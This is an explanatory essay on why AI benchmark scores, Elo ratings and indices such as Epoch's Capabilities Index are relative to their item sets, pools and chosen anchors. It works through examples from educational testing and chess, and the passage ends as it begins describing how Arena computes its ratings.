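# Relative benchmark scores and absolute claims about AI intelligence

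## What makes a benchmark score relative

An AI benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers and outside testers run AI models on it and publish the results, often in a ranked table called a leaderboard. The items used to calculate a score are its item set, and the models or people whose results enter the calculation are its pool. A score is relative when its value depends on the pool, the item set, or a zero and unit chosen for convenience. By that definition, nearly every published AI score is relative, including plain percentages, which look most like absolute amounts.

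Benchmarks entered AI research partly as a replacement for talk about intelligence. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the practice to DARPA, the US defense research agency, which had funded much of the early work and seen its promises fail. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. By the late 1980s DARPA wanted results it could check, so it chose concrete problems, with public data for building systems and unseen data for testing them, and measured progress by the reduction in errors. Claims about intelligence have since returned, now alongside benchmark scores. On the launch page for its recent model *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes the model as the most intelligent in the world and, a few lines later, lists a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level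 mathematics problems.

### The kinds of score

That 98% is a percent-correct score, the share of items a model got right. A contest rating comes from pairwise comparisons. Two models attempt the same task, one wins, and a formula such as Elo, originally developed for chess, turns many wins and losses into a number for each model. A rank is a place in an ordered list. A percentile rank is the percentage of scores in some group that fall below a given score.

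A composite index combines several scores using a fixed formula that someone has to choose. One example is the Intelligence Index published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 15% of the total weight to AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate, which rewards a model for not guessing when it does not know. A one-point gain in accuracy therefore raises the index twice as much as a one-point improvement in the hallucination score. A hospital might well prefer the opposite weighting, which might rank the models differently.

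A model usually has several of these scores. In April 2026 a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with an Elo rating of 2003 (13th of 1,064 entries), an Intelligence Index of 57.28 (3rd of 461), a score of 26.17 on AA-Omniscience (2nd of 367) and a rating of 1752.68 on GDPval, a test of professional work (3rd of 339). The Elo and GDPval ratings come from different contests among different pools, so the 250-point difference between them is not meaningful, even though the two numbers look as if they share a scale.

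### One pupil, two classes, two papers

For example, an eleven-year-old named Ana gets 18 of 20 routine sums right on a test, which is 90%. Nobody else in her class of 25 gets more than 16, so she comes first. Her percentile rank is 96, because 24 of the 25 scores are lower than hers.

That week Ana's family moves. Her new class took the same paper, and 19 of its pupils got 19 or 20 sums right, so her 18 ranks twentieth among the 25 pupils, including Ana. Five pupils scored lower, which gives her a percentile rank of 20. The next morning, with her arithmetic unchanged since Monday, Ana solves 8 of the 20 word problems the teacher hands out, or 40%.

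Ana's rank fell because she was compared with a different group of test takers, while a change in the questions lowered her percentage. Rank and percentage can also change independently. If nearly everyone did badly on the word problems, Ana's 40% might be the highest score in the group.

### Standing in a group and doing stated tasks

Educational testing has had names for these two ways of reading a score since the early 1960s. The National Council on Measurement in Education's *Assessment Glossary* defines a norm-referenced interpretation as one that compares a test-taker's performance with the distribution of performance in a specified reference population. A criterion-referenced interpretation relates the performance to a defined domain of tasks. For example, "twentieth of 25" is norm-referenced, while "can add two three-digit numbers" is criterion-referenced.

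A 1963 article by the psychologist Robert Glaser popularized the distinction, though Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, found the term "criterion-referenced" a year earlier, in a chapter Glaser wrote with David Klaus. The testing scholar James Popham describes its origin in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). During the Second World War, Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing them with earlier trainees. This worked because the air force had few places and wanted the best applicants. Glaser later worked on programmed instruction, a method that led students through small steps. Its designers revised the materials until almost everyone learned. Almost everyone then scored near the top, so comparing students became pointless. Glaser proposed reporting what a student could or could not do, a result "independent of reference to the performance of others".

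AI benchmark scores are compressed in the same way. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a test of recognizing handwritten digits, and that researchers regard it as solved. The test can hardly distinguish between good models now, but a high score is still good evidence that a model can read those digits.

Popham insists that "criterion-referenced" and "norm-referenced" describe interpretations of test results, never tests themselves. Suppose a year's spelling lessons cover 250 difficult words, and a pupil spells 90% of a representative sample correctly. The criterion-referenced interpretation is that the pupil has mastered about 90% of the list. A norm-referenced interpretation of the same result could place the pupil at the 98th, 78th or 30th percentile, depending on how well the comparison group spells.

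Glaser used "criterion" to mean the behavior to which a test is tied, but almost from the start many educators took it to mean a pass mark. Glass met one expert who always set the standard for mastery at two-thirds of the items because he was a "liberal guy", another who required 70%, and a third who was proud of demanding 90%. None of them asked whether the items would be easy or hard. Saying that a model "passed the 90% mark" is therefore no more criterion-referenced than giving its rank, unless it comes with a description of what the model had to do.

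### Why percent correct is relative too

A percentage of correct answers depends on the test's items, sometimes heavily, even though it can look absolute because calculating it requires no other test-takers. Glass found two items on a reading test for second-graders that tested the same very narrow skill, recognizing the spelling "ir". 56% of pupils correctly marked "firm" when the choices were *firm*, *form* and *farm*, while 88% correctly marked "girl" when the choices were *goal*, *girl* and *grill*. In New Jersey, seventh-graders' addition scores depended on the page layout, averaging 86% with the numbers set out vertically and 46% with the numbers in a row.

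GPT-6 Astra's scores show the same spread in an AI. It scored 98% in research mathematics but 33.2% on GDP.pdf, a test of reading professional documents that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. The test requires models to combine evidence scattered across 4,592 pages of text, tables, charts and footnotes. The 33.2% was the highest score among the models in the report, so the top-ranked model failed about two tasks in three.

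That figure is low partly because of the scoring rule. Experts wrote 1,275 criteria for the answers, and a task counts only if the response meets every criterion that applies to it. If a task has twelve criteria and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all twelve is about 28% (0.9¹²). A tester who averaged over criteria would report 90% for the same answers.

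### What the numbers on a scale can carry

Even when the pool and the items are fixed, arithmetic on the scores may not be meaningful. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how much the numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. The standard example is the hardness scale for minerals, where one may replace the numbers with any others that keep the minerals in the same order. On an interval scale, the size of the gaps also has meaning, so one may only multiply by a positive constant and add another constant, x′ = ax + b, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one may only multiply by a positive constant, x′ = ax, and statements such as "twice as much" hold in any unit. Length and temperature in kelvins are measured on ratio scales.

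Temperature shows how a reader can infer more from a scale than it supports. Readings of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 86 degrees Fahrenheit. The two steps are equal on both scales, so a reader can safely call them equal. But the ratio of the second reading to the first is 2 in Celsius and only 1.36 in Fahrenheit, because the two scales put zero at different temperatures. On the absolute scale, where ratios are meaningful, the 20-degree day is about 3.5% hotter than the 10-degree day.

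Stevens put intelligence among the things psychologists assess on ordinal scales that "try to approximate interval scales", and thought it unnecessary to define zero intelligence. A table in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, adapted from his later work, lists raw test scores as ordinal and counts as ratio. Both entries are right, even though a raw score is usually a count. Sixty correct answers are twice as many as thirty, but as a measure of how much mathematics a pupil knows, 60 is only more than 30, and we can't tell from the scores how much more. The same table lists standard scores, which include IQ, as interval, with a question mark. It is disputed whether AI ratings belong there without the question mark.

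### From a score to a trait, and from a trait to intelligence

A reader who sees that a model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 may infer that it is very good at mathematics, and then that it is very intelligent, but each inference needs its own support.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. Even the most modest inference, from the items tested to unseen items of the same kind, requires that the tested items were not used in building the model, that they are independent samples from one population, and that there are enough of them. If these conditions hold, the score estimates how the model would do on other items from that population. A claim about the model's ability in mathematics also requires an argument that the items represent mathematics, and evidence that other reasonable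 tests of mathematics give similar results.

Any method of scoring a benchmark assumes some theory of the trait being measured, even when nobody states one. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that plain averaging treats all items as equally informative about capability. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that jointly estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty, can treat some items as more informative than others. Two models with the same percentage of correct answers can then receive different ability estimates because they failed different items. Jo and Wilson add that a single question on a broad test such as MMLU-Pro may require factual recall, language skills and several kinds of reasoning, so a higher total doesn't show which of these improved.

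People were inferring intelligence from measured traits long before AI, and their record is poor. Glaser and Silver (1994), in *Assessment, Testing, and Instruction*, recall that Alfred Binet, whose work led to the modern intelligence test, had collected data for some 15 years by 1905 without arriving at a satisfactory definition of intelligence. He and his colleague Simon built tests for the practical purpose of finding children who were unlikely to succeed in ordinary classes. Lewis Terman then adapted Binet's work in the United States. Glaser and Silver quote an account by Linda Darling-Hammond in which girls scored higher than boys on Terman's 1916 version, and he selected items until the sexes scored equally. He made no such correction for the gaps between rural and urban children or between immigrants and native speakers of English. Which group scored as more intelligent therefore depended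 partly on his choice of items.

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and AI models show a similar pattern across benchmarks. This is a reason to think that different benchmarks partly measure a common trait, and that models can be roughly ranked on it. But the pattern does not establish a zero point or a unit for measuring that trait, or show that the trait should be called "intelligence".

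### Three misreadings

Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings, so the ratio of two ratings can't be read as a ratio of intelligence. In Doroshenko's list, Claude Opus 4.7 has a rating of 2003, about 3.5% higher than Kimi K2.6's 1936. Subtracting 1,900 from every rating would leave them at 103 and 36, and Opus would appear almost three times as strong. The 67-point gap and every forecast based on it would stay the same.

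A model's benchmark score can change because the tests changed, even if the model did not. When Artificial Analysis moved its Intelligence Index to version 4.0, it replaced three older tests with new ones. The Decoder reported that top scores fell from 73 to 50. A reader who saw only those two scores would wrongly conclude that the best AI had lost almost a third of its intelligence. The index has since reached version 4.3. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis announced a small model, Inkling 2 Mini, with a score of 20. That score is meaningful when compared with other models' scores on the same version, but means very little when compared with the earlier 50 or 73.

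A rank shows how a model compares with others in its group, not its level of ability. On one mathematics test in Doroshenko's list, Kimi K2.6 scored 15.62 and came second in a pool of 8. On another, it scored 71.74 and came third in a pool of 26. Ranks also depend on what counts as a competitor. The Elo list enters a model separately for each setting of how long it may reason, so GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each hold at least two of the twelve places above Claude Opus 4.7. If each model is counted once, Opus moves from thirteenth to eleventh or better.

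## How ability and difficulty ratings are computed from each other

An Elo rating has meaning only through the forecasts it produces. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected share of contests that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

When A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is 0.562, so A should win 1/1.562 of the contests, or 64%. The expected win rate is the same for ratings of 1100 and 1000 as for 2900 and 2800.

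LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* is a late 2023 report on a website where the public votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. It lists GPT-4-Turbo at 1217, Claude 2.1 at 1118 and PPLX-7B-Online at 1016. The gaps are 99 and 102 points, so GPT-4-Turbo should win about 64% of its contests with Claude 2.1, and Claude 2.1 should win about 64% of its contests with PPLX-7B-Online. By the same formula, the 67-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 in Doroshenko's list gives the higher-rated model an expected win rate of about 60%.

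The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published the same relationship in another form in 1952. In their model each player has a positive strength s, and

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Setting s = 10^(R/400) turns this into the Elo formula. If A leads B by 100 points, A has 1.78 times B's strength, and 1.78/(1.78 + 1) is again 64%. The ratio of their strengths gives the odds of winning, so A wins 1.78 contests for every one that B wins.

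Ratings are computed by running the formula backwards, from results to rating gaps. If A wins 64 of 100 contests with B, a gap of 100 points makes that result most likely. If B also wins 64 of 100 contests with C, then A is 200 points ahead of C and should win 76% of contests between them, even if they have never competed.

Chess federations update a player's rating after each game by adding K × (result − forecast), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K determines how fast ratings move. With K = 32, a player with a 64% forecast gains 11.5 points after a win and drops 20.5 after a loss. If the player wins 64% of the games, the gains and losses cancel out. The alternative is to use all the results at once and find the ratings that make them most likely. LMSYS switched to that method because it had every vote on file and most of its models did not change over time.

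### Questions as opponents

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model for tests with the same structure:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

The Rasch formula is the Elo formula with an item in place of the opponent. The item's difficulty is its rating, and a right answer counts as a win for the test-taker and a wrong one as a win for the item. The units differ because Rasch's formula uses e where Elo's uses 10 and doesn't divide by 400, so one Rasch unit equals about 174 Elo points. Statisticians write 1/(1 + e^(−x)) as σ(x), so the Rasch formula becomes σ(ability − difficulty).

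Any two chess players can play each other, but pupils taking a test only answer items, so two pupils have to be compared through their results on those items. Ana, the pupil in the earlier example, got 18 of 20 routine sums and 8 of 20 word problems right. Suppose that Ben, from another class, tries only the word problems.

| | Routine sums | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
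| Ben | not taken | 12 of 20 |

To keep the arithmetic short, this example treats all the items on one paper as equally difficult. Ana's odds of getting a routine sum right are 18 to 2, or 9. The natural logarithm of 9 is 2.2, so her ability is 2.2 above the difficulty of the sums. Her odds on the word problems are 8 to 12, which has a logarithm of −0.4, so her ability is 0.4 below their difficulty. The word problems are therefore 2.6 units harder than the sums. Ben's odds on the word problems are 12 to 8, so his ability is 0.4 above their difficulty and 3.0 above that of the sums. The formula predicts that he would get 95% of the routine sums right, or 19 out of 20, although he has never seen that paper.

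### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, rates models in much the same way. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses an equation that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out as follows:

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

Each item here is a whole benchmark, and the score is a model's average on it. Ho and colleagues used averages because results for individual questions are not available for many benchmarks. They compare a benchmark's difficulty to the Elo rating of a chess puzzle.

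A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. The Rasch model sets the slope to 1 for every item, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have different slopes and the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by each slope gives 0.37 and 0.97, which correspond to expected scores of 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model with an ability of 140 has a higher expected score on WeirdML (39%) than on ARC-AGI (about 25%).

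A model needs about 35 more points of ability to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 more on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes sharply between models with abilities close to 145. Models well above that level all have expected scores near 100%, and those well below it near 0%, so the benchmark hardly separates models within either group.

The equation gives each model a single ability rating for all kinds of tasks, which Ho and colleagues call a simplification. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. Some errors followed a pattern, with several Claude models scoring higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

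### Fitting an incomplete table

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores in a complete table. From these they estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, 255 numbers in total.

The program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, so it initially predicts a score of 50% for every model on every benchmark. It then adjusts all 255 numbers together to reduce the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. This takes a few seconds at most. The program doesn't use release dates or the amount of computing power used in training.

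Ability and difficulty ratings depend on each other, since a high score is evidence of high ability only if the benchmark is difficult, and a benchmark looks difficult only if able models do badly on it. Both can still be computed if the benchmarks have enough models in common. Ana and Ben's table gave definite answers because Ana had taken both papers. Without her, nothing would have connected Ben's result to the routine sums. Similarly, if one group of models had taken only one set of benchmarks and the rest only another, no calculation could put the two groups on a common scale. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Even with enough overlap, some difficulty ratings are unreliable, especially for new benchmarks on which few models have done well.

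The public index has since grown to 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) announced a new fitting method. Instead of looking for one best set of numbers, it produces thousands of sets that are plausible given the scores. Epoch AI publishes each model's average across these sets, with a range covering the middle 90%. A model now qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after they are adjusted to make benchmarks comparable.

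The new method uses a probability distribution that cannot produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that this choice affects the results. The shape of the curve suggests why it might. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an expected score of 99% requires an ability 4.6 above the difficulty, and 99.9% requires 6.9. Going from 99% to 99.9% therefore takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 91%.

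### Why the data leave the zero and unit open

However many scores Epoch AI collects, they cannot show where zero is on the scale. Suppose someone adds 100 to every ability and every difficulty. Then

slope × ((ability + 100) − (difficulty + 100)) = slope × (ability − difficulty)

and every predicted score is the same as before. The unit is equally free. If someone multiplies every ability and difficulty by 10 and divides every slope by 10, then

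(slope/10) × (10 × ability − 10 × difficulty) = slope × (ability − difficulty)

and again no prediction changes. Since the different versions predict the same scores, no benchmark result could ever favor one over another. The penalty on large values in Ho and colleagues' program does favor some versions, but that preference comes from the program and carries no information about the models.

Even the direction of the scale is a convention. Higher numbers mean better models only because analysts keep the slopes positive. Multiplying every ability, difficulty and slope by −1 would put the best model at the bottom without changing any prediction.

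Elo and Rasch ratings have an arbitrary zero because their forecasts depend only on the differences between ratings. Their unit is also arbitrary, since it is set by the slope written into the formula. Replacing the 400 in the Elo formula with 200 would halve every gap between ratings and leave the forecasts unchanged.

Anyone who publishes such ratings therefore has to make two choices that the data don't determine. Ho and colleagues anchored their scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This makes a model's ability the logarithm of its expected odds on WinoGrande. GPT-5's ability of 2.65 corresponds to an expected WinoGrande score of 93%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.81 to 86%.

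Epoch AI shifts and stretches the scale of its public index so that two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150. Anthropic released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the anchor is the first, from June 2024. The data with *AI capabilities progress has sped up* list that version at exactly 130.00, with no range of uncertainty, and the October 2024 version at 134.10. The GPT-5 anchor's reasoning effort has varied. Epoch AI gave it as medium in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, but the later data assign 150.00 to GPT-5 at high effort.

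### The same models on two scales

In the paper, GPT-5's ability is 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is 1.81, so a reader who took the ratio literally would conclude that GPT-5 was 46% more capable. On the public index, their scores are 150 and 130, which would make GPT-5 only 15% more capable. If Epoch AI had anchored Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 30 and GPT-5 at 50, the figure would be 67%.

The two anchors are enough to work out the conversion. A gap of 0.84 on the paper's scale has to become a gap of 20, so each of the paper's units is worth 20/0.84 = 23.8 index points, and

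index value = 86.9 + 23.8 × paper value

WinoGrande's difficulty moves from 0 to 86.9, and its slope shrinks from 1 to 1/23.8, or 0.042. GPT-5 is now 63.1 points above the benchmark, and 0.042 × 63.1 is 2.65, so its expected score is still 93%.

The table applies this conversion to seven models. Its last two columns give Epoch AI's published values, first from the data accompanying *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which run to December 2025, and then from the index as of September 1, 2026.

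| Model | Ho and colleagues | Converted | Index, data to December 2025 | Index, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 125.80 | 126.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130.0 | 130.00 | 130.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 133.8 | 134.10 | 134.29 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 136.7 | 137.16 | 137.63 |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 138.3 | 136.43 | 136.64 |
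| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 146.76 | 147.06 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150.0 | 150.00 | 150.00 |

The conversion keeps the models in the same order. It also preserves the ratio of one gap to another, because subtracting two values cancels the 86.9 and dividing two gaps cancels the 23.8. On the paper's scale, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 0.16 above the June version, which is 19% of the gap between the June version and GPT-5. After conversion, the difference is 3.8 points, still 19% of that gap.

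Ho and colleagues similarly suggest reading their numbers in units of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which many readers know from using both models. They describe o1-mini as half that jump above GPT-4. A ratio between two rates of progress is also a ratio of gaps, so changing the scale does not affect it. The claim that equal gaps are equal amounts of ability needs a separate argument.

The published index values differ slightly from the converted ones because the index comes from separate fits to different data. Most of the differences are under one point, but o1-mini is almost two points lower than the conversion predicts. It ranks above GPT-4.5 in the paper but below it on the index. Measured in jumps from GPT-4 to GPT-5, it falls from 0.53 to 0.44. Changing only the scale preserves the order of the models and the ratios of the gaps between them, but a new fit can change both.

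### Why old scores move

A new fit can change a model's rating even if nobody has tested the model again. Suppose a third pupil, Cara, takes both of Ana's papers and gets 16 of the 20 routine sums and 10 of the 20 word problems right. Based on Cara's results, the word problems are 1.4 units harder than the sums, compared with 2.6 units based on Ana's.

The Rasch model uses a single difficulty gap between the sums and the word problems, chosen to fit both Ana and Cara as well as possible. Each got 26 of 40 items right, so the model gives them the same ability, and the best fit follows their combined results of 85% on the sums and 45% on the word problems. This makes the word problems 1.9 units harder than the sums. Ben's ability is still 0.4 above the difficulty of the word problems, so his ability measured from the sums falls from 3.0 to 2.3, and his predicted score on the routine sums drops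 from 95% to 91%. Ana's ability also falls, from 2.2 to 1.7, although neither she nor Ben has answered another question.

New models can shift the index in the same way, by changing the estimated difficulties and slopes of the benchmarks they share with older models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that values "may shift slightly even for models whose data have not changed". GPT-5 nano, a small model from August 2025, had an ECI of 138.81 in an early table, 139.77 in a table with data up to December 2025, and 141.11 in a September 2026 table. LLaMA-7B, from February 2023, rose from 91.44 to 95.96 between the last two tables. The models themselves did not improve, though new test results for them could explain part of the change.

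The scores of the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, stay fixed even when their results change. If new data brought the two models closer together, Epoch AI would stretch the scale until they were 20 points apart again, which would change the other models' scores. For example, if the gap shrank by 10% before rescaling, a model 10 points above GPT-5 would rise to 11.1 points above it without any change in its own results.

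Epoch AI separately rescales each plausible set of numbers from the Bayesian fit, so GPT-5 is at 150 in all of them and has no range, even though its ability is not known exactly. Uncertainty about the two anchors becomes part of the other models' ranges, which describe their positions relative to those anchors.

Refitting usually changes values more than ranks. For *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI added models from before 2023, which the regular index leaves out, and refitted everything. Claude 3 Haiku's rank changed the most, from 97th to 102nd, and almost all the other models moved by at most one place.

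Fixing the benchmarks' difficulties can also keep scores stable. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI does this for versions of the index that cover a single field, such as mathematics. It takes the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates only the models' abilities. Adding a model would then not change the other models' scores, but any error in the original difficulties would remain in every later score.

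### What an ECI value means

In its FAQ, Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves" and the scale "arbitrary", but says that comparisons between models are meaningful. It also says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. There is no maximum score, and Epoch AI may revise the anchors as new models and benchmarks come in.

*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, November 2026) reported a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. That is 24 points above GPT-5, or 1.2 times the gap between the June 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

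Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because the index aims to capture a broad capability that is useful across many tasks. On its page for the index, Epoch AI explains steep slopes by saying that "a little extra intelligence goes a long way". In the equation, that extra intelligence is a difference in ability, estimated from benchmark scores. The same page has a chart that converts an ECI value into expected scores on particular benchmarks. An ECI of 150, for instance, corresponds to about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

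## How the other models on a leaderboard change a model's score

If the Bradley–Terry model describes a set of contests correctly, the gap between two models does not depend on which opponents they face. Suppose A is 100 points stronger than B. Against an opponent at B's level, A wins 64% of contests and B wins 50%. Against an opponent 200 points above B, A wins 36% and B wins 24%. Both pairs of results imply the same 100-point gap.

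A plain win rate depends on which opponents a model faced. If A had faced only the strong opponent and B only the weak one, B would have the better record, 50% to 36%. A Bradley–Terry fit corrects for this, as long as other contests show how strong the two opponents are. New models can join the pool without raising or lowering the old ratings on average, because their results only add evidence about the same fixed gaps in strength.

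All of this requires that one number per model can explain the results of every pairing. When it can't, a model's rating is a kind of average over the opponents it was compared with, and would have been different with other opponents.

### Cycles and copies

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of contests. No three ratings can reproduce these results, since A would have to be above B, B above C, and C above A. The best Bradley–Terry fit rates all three equally and predicts 50% for every contest. Each one's average win rate is also 50%.

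Then someone enters a copy of B under another name. The copy gets the same results as B against A and C, and wins half its contests with B.

| | against A | against B | against B's copy | against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 40% | 53% |
| B | 40% | – | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| B's copy | 40% | 50% | – | 60% | 50% |
| C | 60% | 40% | 40% | – | 47% |

A now has two opponents it usually beats, and C has two it usually loses to. If every pair meets equally often, a new Bradley–Terry fit puts A 17 points above B and 35 points above C. A and C have not changed, and C still wins 60% of its contests with A, although the new ratings imply it would win 45%.

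Real leaderboards contain many near-copies, because developers release several versions of a model and some leaderboards list each reasoning setting as a separate entry. So a developer with a large family of similar models can change its rivals' ratings without intending to.

How often each pair of models is compared can have a similar effect. If the copy is removed and A and B are compared twice as often as the other pairs, A ends up 28 points above B, with C halfway between them. Counting each pair equally would give the three models equal scores again. It would not correct the effect of the copy, because every pair in that example already counts equally.

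A cycle can arise even when every voter is consistent. If a third of users rank the models A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues argue in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) that chatbot users do differ in this way, since some want caution and others creativity, and some want short answers and others thorough ones.

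They also show that a single rating can hide how users' preferences differ, even when there is no cycle. In their example, 60% of users rank six models from a to f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The Bradley–Terry ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f, so its top three are the three models that 40% of users like least. The same pairwise results, and therefore the same ratings, could come from a population in which everyone's favorite is a, b or c.

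### Win rate over the other models

Some benchmarks with many tasks also score models by mean win rate, the share of task-by-task comparisons with other models in which a model does better. This avoids averaging accuracy on one task with, say, an error measure on another. It also makes every model's score depend on which other models are in the pool.

Suppose model A scores higher than model B on two of three tasks, so A leads by 67% to 33%. Models C and D then join the leaderboard.

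| | Order with two models | Order with four models |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Task 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Task 3 | B, A | B, C, D, A |

A beats each of its three opponents on two tasks out of three, so its win rate is still 67%. B still beats A on only one task, but it beats C and D on all three, so it wins seven comparisons out of nine, or 78%. B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed. A Bradley–Terry fit to all 18 comparisons among the four models would also put B first, because it orders models by total wins when every pair is compared equally often.

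The new order is defensible. With only A and B, nobody could tell whether A had lost the third task narrowly or badly. Adding C and D shows that A did poorly enough there for two otherwise weak models to beat it, while B never ranked below second. But that evidence depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. If C and D had been worse than A on the third task too, A would have stayed ahead.

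Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, show that no way of combining rankings avoids the problem entirely. They treat tasks as voters and models as candidates, and apply a theorem about elections that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. The theorem covers benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models that use only the order of the models on each task and must produce a ranking for every possible set of orders. If such a benchmark ranks model X above model Y whenever X beats Y on every task, and no single task decides every result, then the order of X and Y must sometimes depend on other models.

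In the paper's example, two models tie for first place overall on a benchmark of nine tasks. Adding a model that loses to one of them on all nine tasks but beats the other on three breaks the tie, even though the original models keep the same order on every task.

The theorem does not apply to benchmarks that average scores, because adding a model to the list cannot change another model's average. But a task on which scores range from 20% to 80% influences the average far more than one on which they range from 88% to 92%, even if the second is just as important.

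Zhang and Hardt then measured how serious these problems are in eleven benchmarks that combine rankings and seven that average scores. They gave each benchmark a diversity value, which is 0 if all its tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. They also calculated how far the final ranking could move after changes that should be irrelevant. For example, in the averaging benchmarks they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which narrows the gaps between models but should not change their order on that task.

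The more diverse benchmarks were also less stable. A benchmark that repeats a single task is perfectly stable but measures only one thing. Adding tasks that rank the models differently makes the benchmark broader but also more sensitive to irrelevant changes. The stability measure is based on the largest shift that such changes can produce, so an ordinary update should usually cause a smaller one.

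HELM, a large collection of language-model tests from Stanford, ranked models by mean win rate at the time. Zhang and Hardt took the most accurate fifth of its models and ranked them on their own, then ranked them again with the other models included. Adding the other models changed the order of the top ones. *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* also found HELM's mean win rate unreliable, because removing a low-ranked model could change the leader.

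### Separate pools in chess

Chess players know a more extreme form of this dependence. Suppose the players on two islands all start at 1500 and never play anyone from the other island. The best player on each island might reach 2000, even if the weakest player on one could beat the strongest on the other. Each island's ratings would predict its own games well, but ratings from different islands couldn't be compared because no game links the two scales.

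One traveler can link the two islands' ratings. If a player rated 1800 at home performs like a 1600 player on the second island, the second island's ratings need another 200 points to match the first's. But if the traveler played 50 points below their usual form during the trip, the conversion will be wrong by 50 points for everyone on the second island.

Notes from the University at Buffalo put the best chess programs' Elo ratings above 3600, while only 13 people have ever reached 2800. Under the Elo formula, a person rated 800 points below a program has an expected score of about 1%. Chess programs earn their ratings mostly by playing other programs, so few games test that prediction directly. The programs are undoubtedly stronger, but the two ratings make the size of the gap look much more certain than it is.

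The top players in a rating pool can also lose points without playing worse. More than 50 chess players had ratings of 2700 or higher before the pandemic, and 31 do now, possibly because of deflation. If both players in a game have the same K, the winner gains exactly as many points as the loser gives up. A teenager who has improved a lot since their last rated game will then take points from established players, even if those players are as good as ever, until the teenager's rating catches up.

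### How Arena computes its scores

Arena, the company that grew out of LMSYS's Chatbot Arena and was for a time called LMArena, runs the best-known rating pool in AI. Visitors write prompts and vote on answers from two models without knowing which models they are. Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes.

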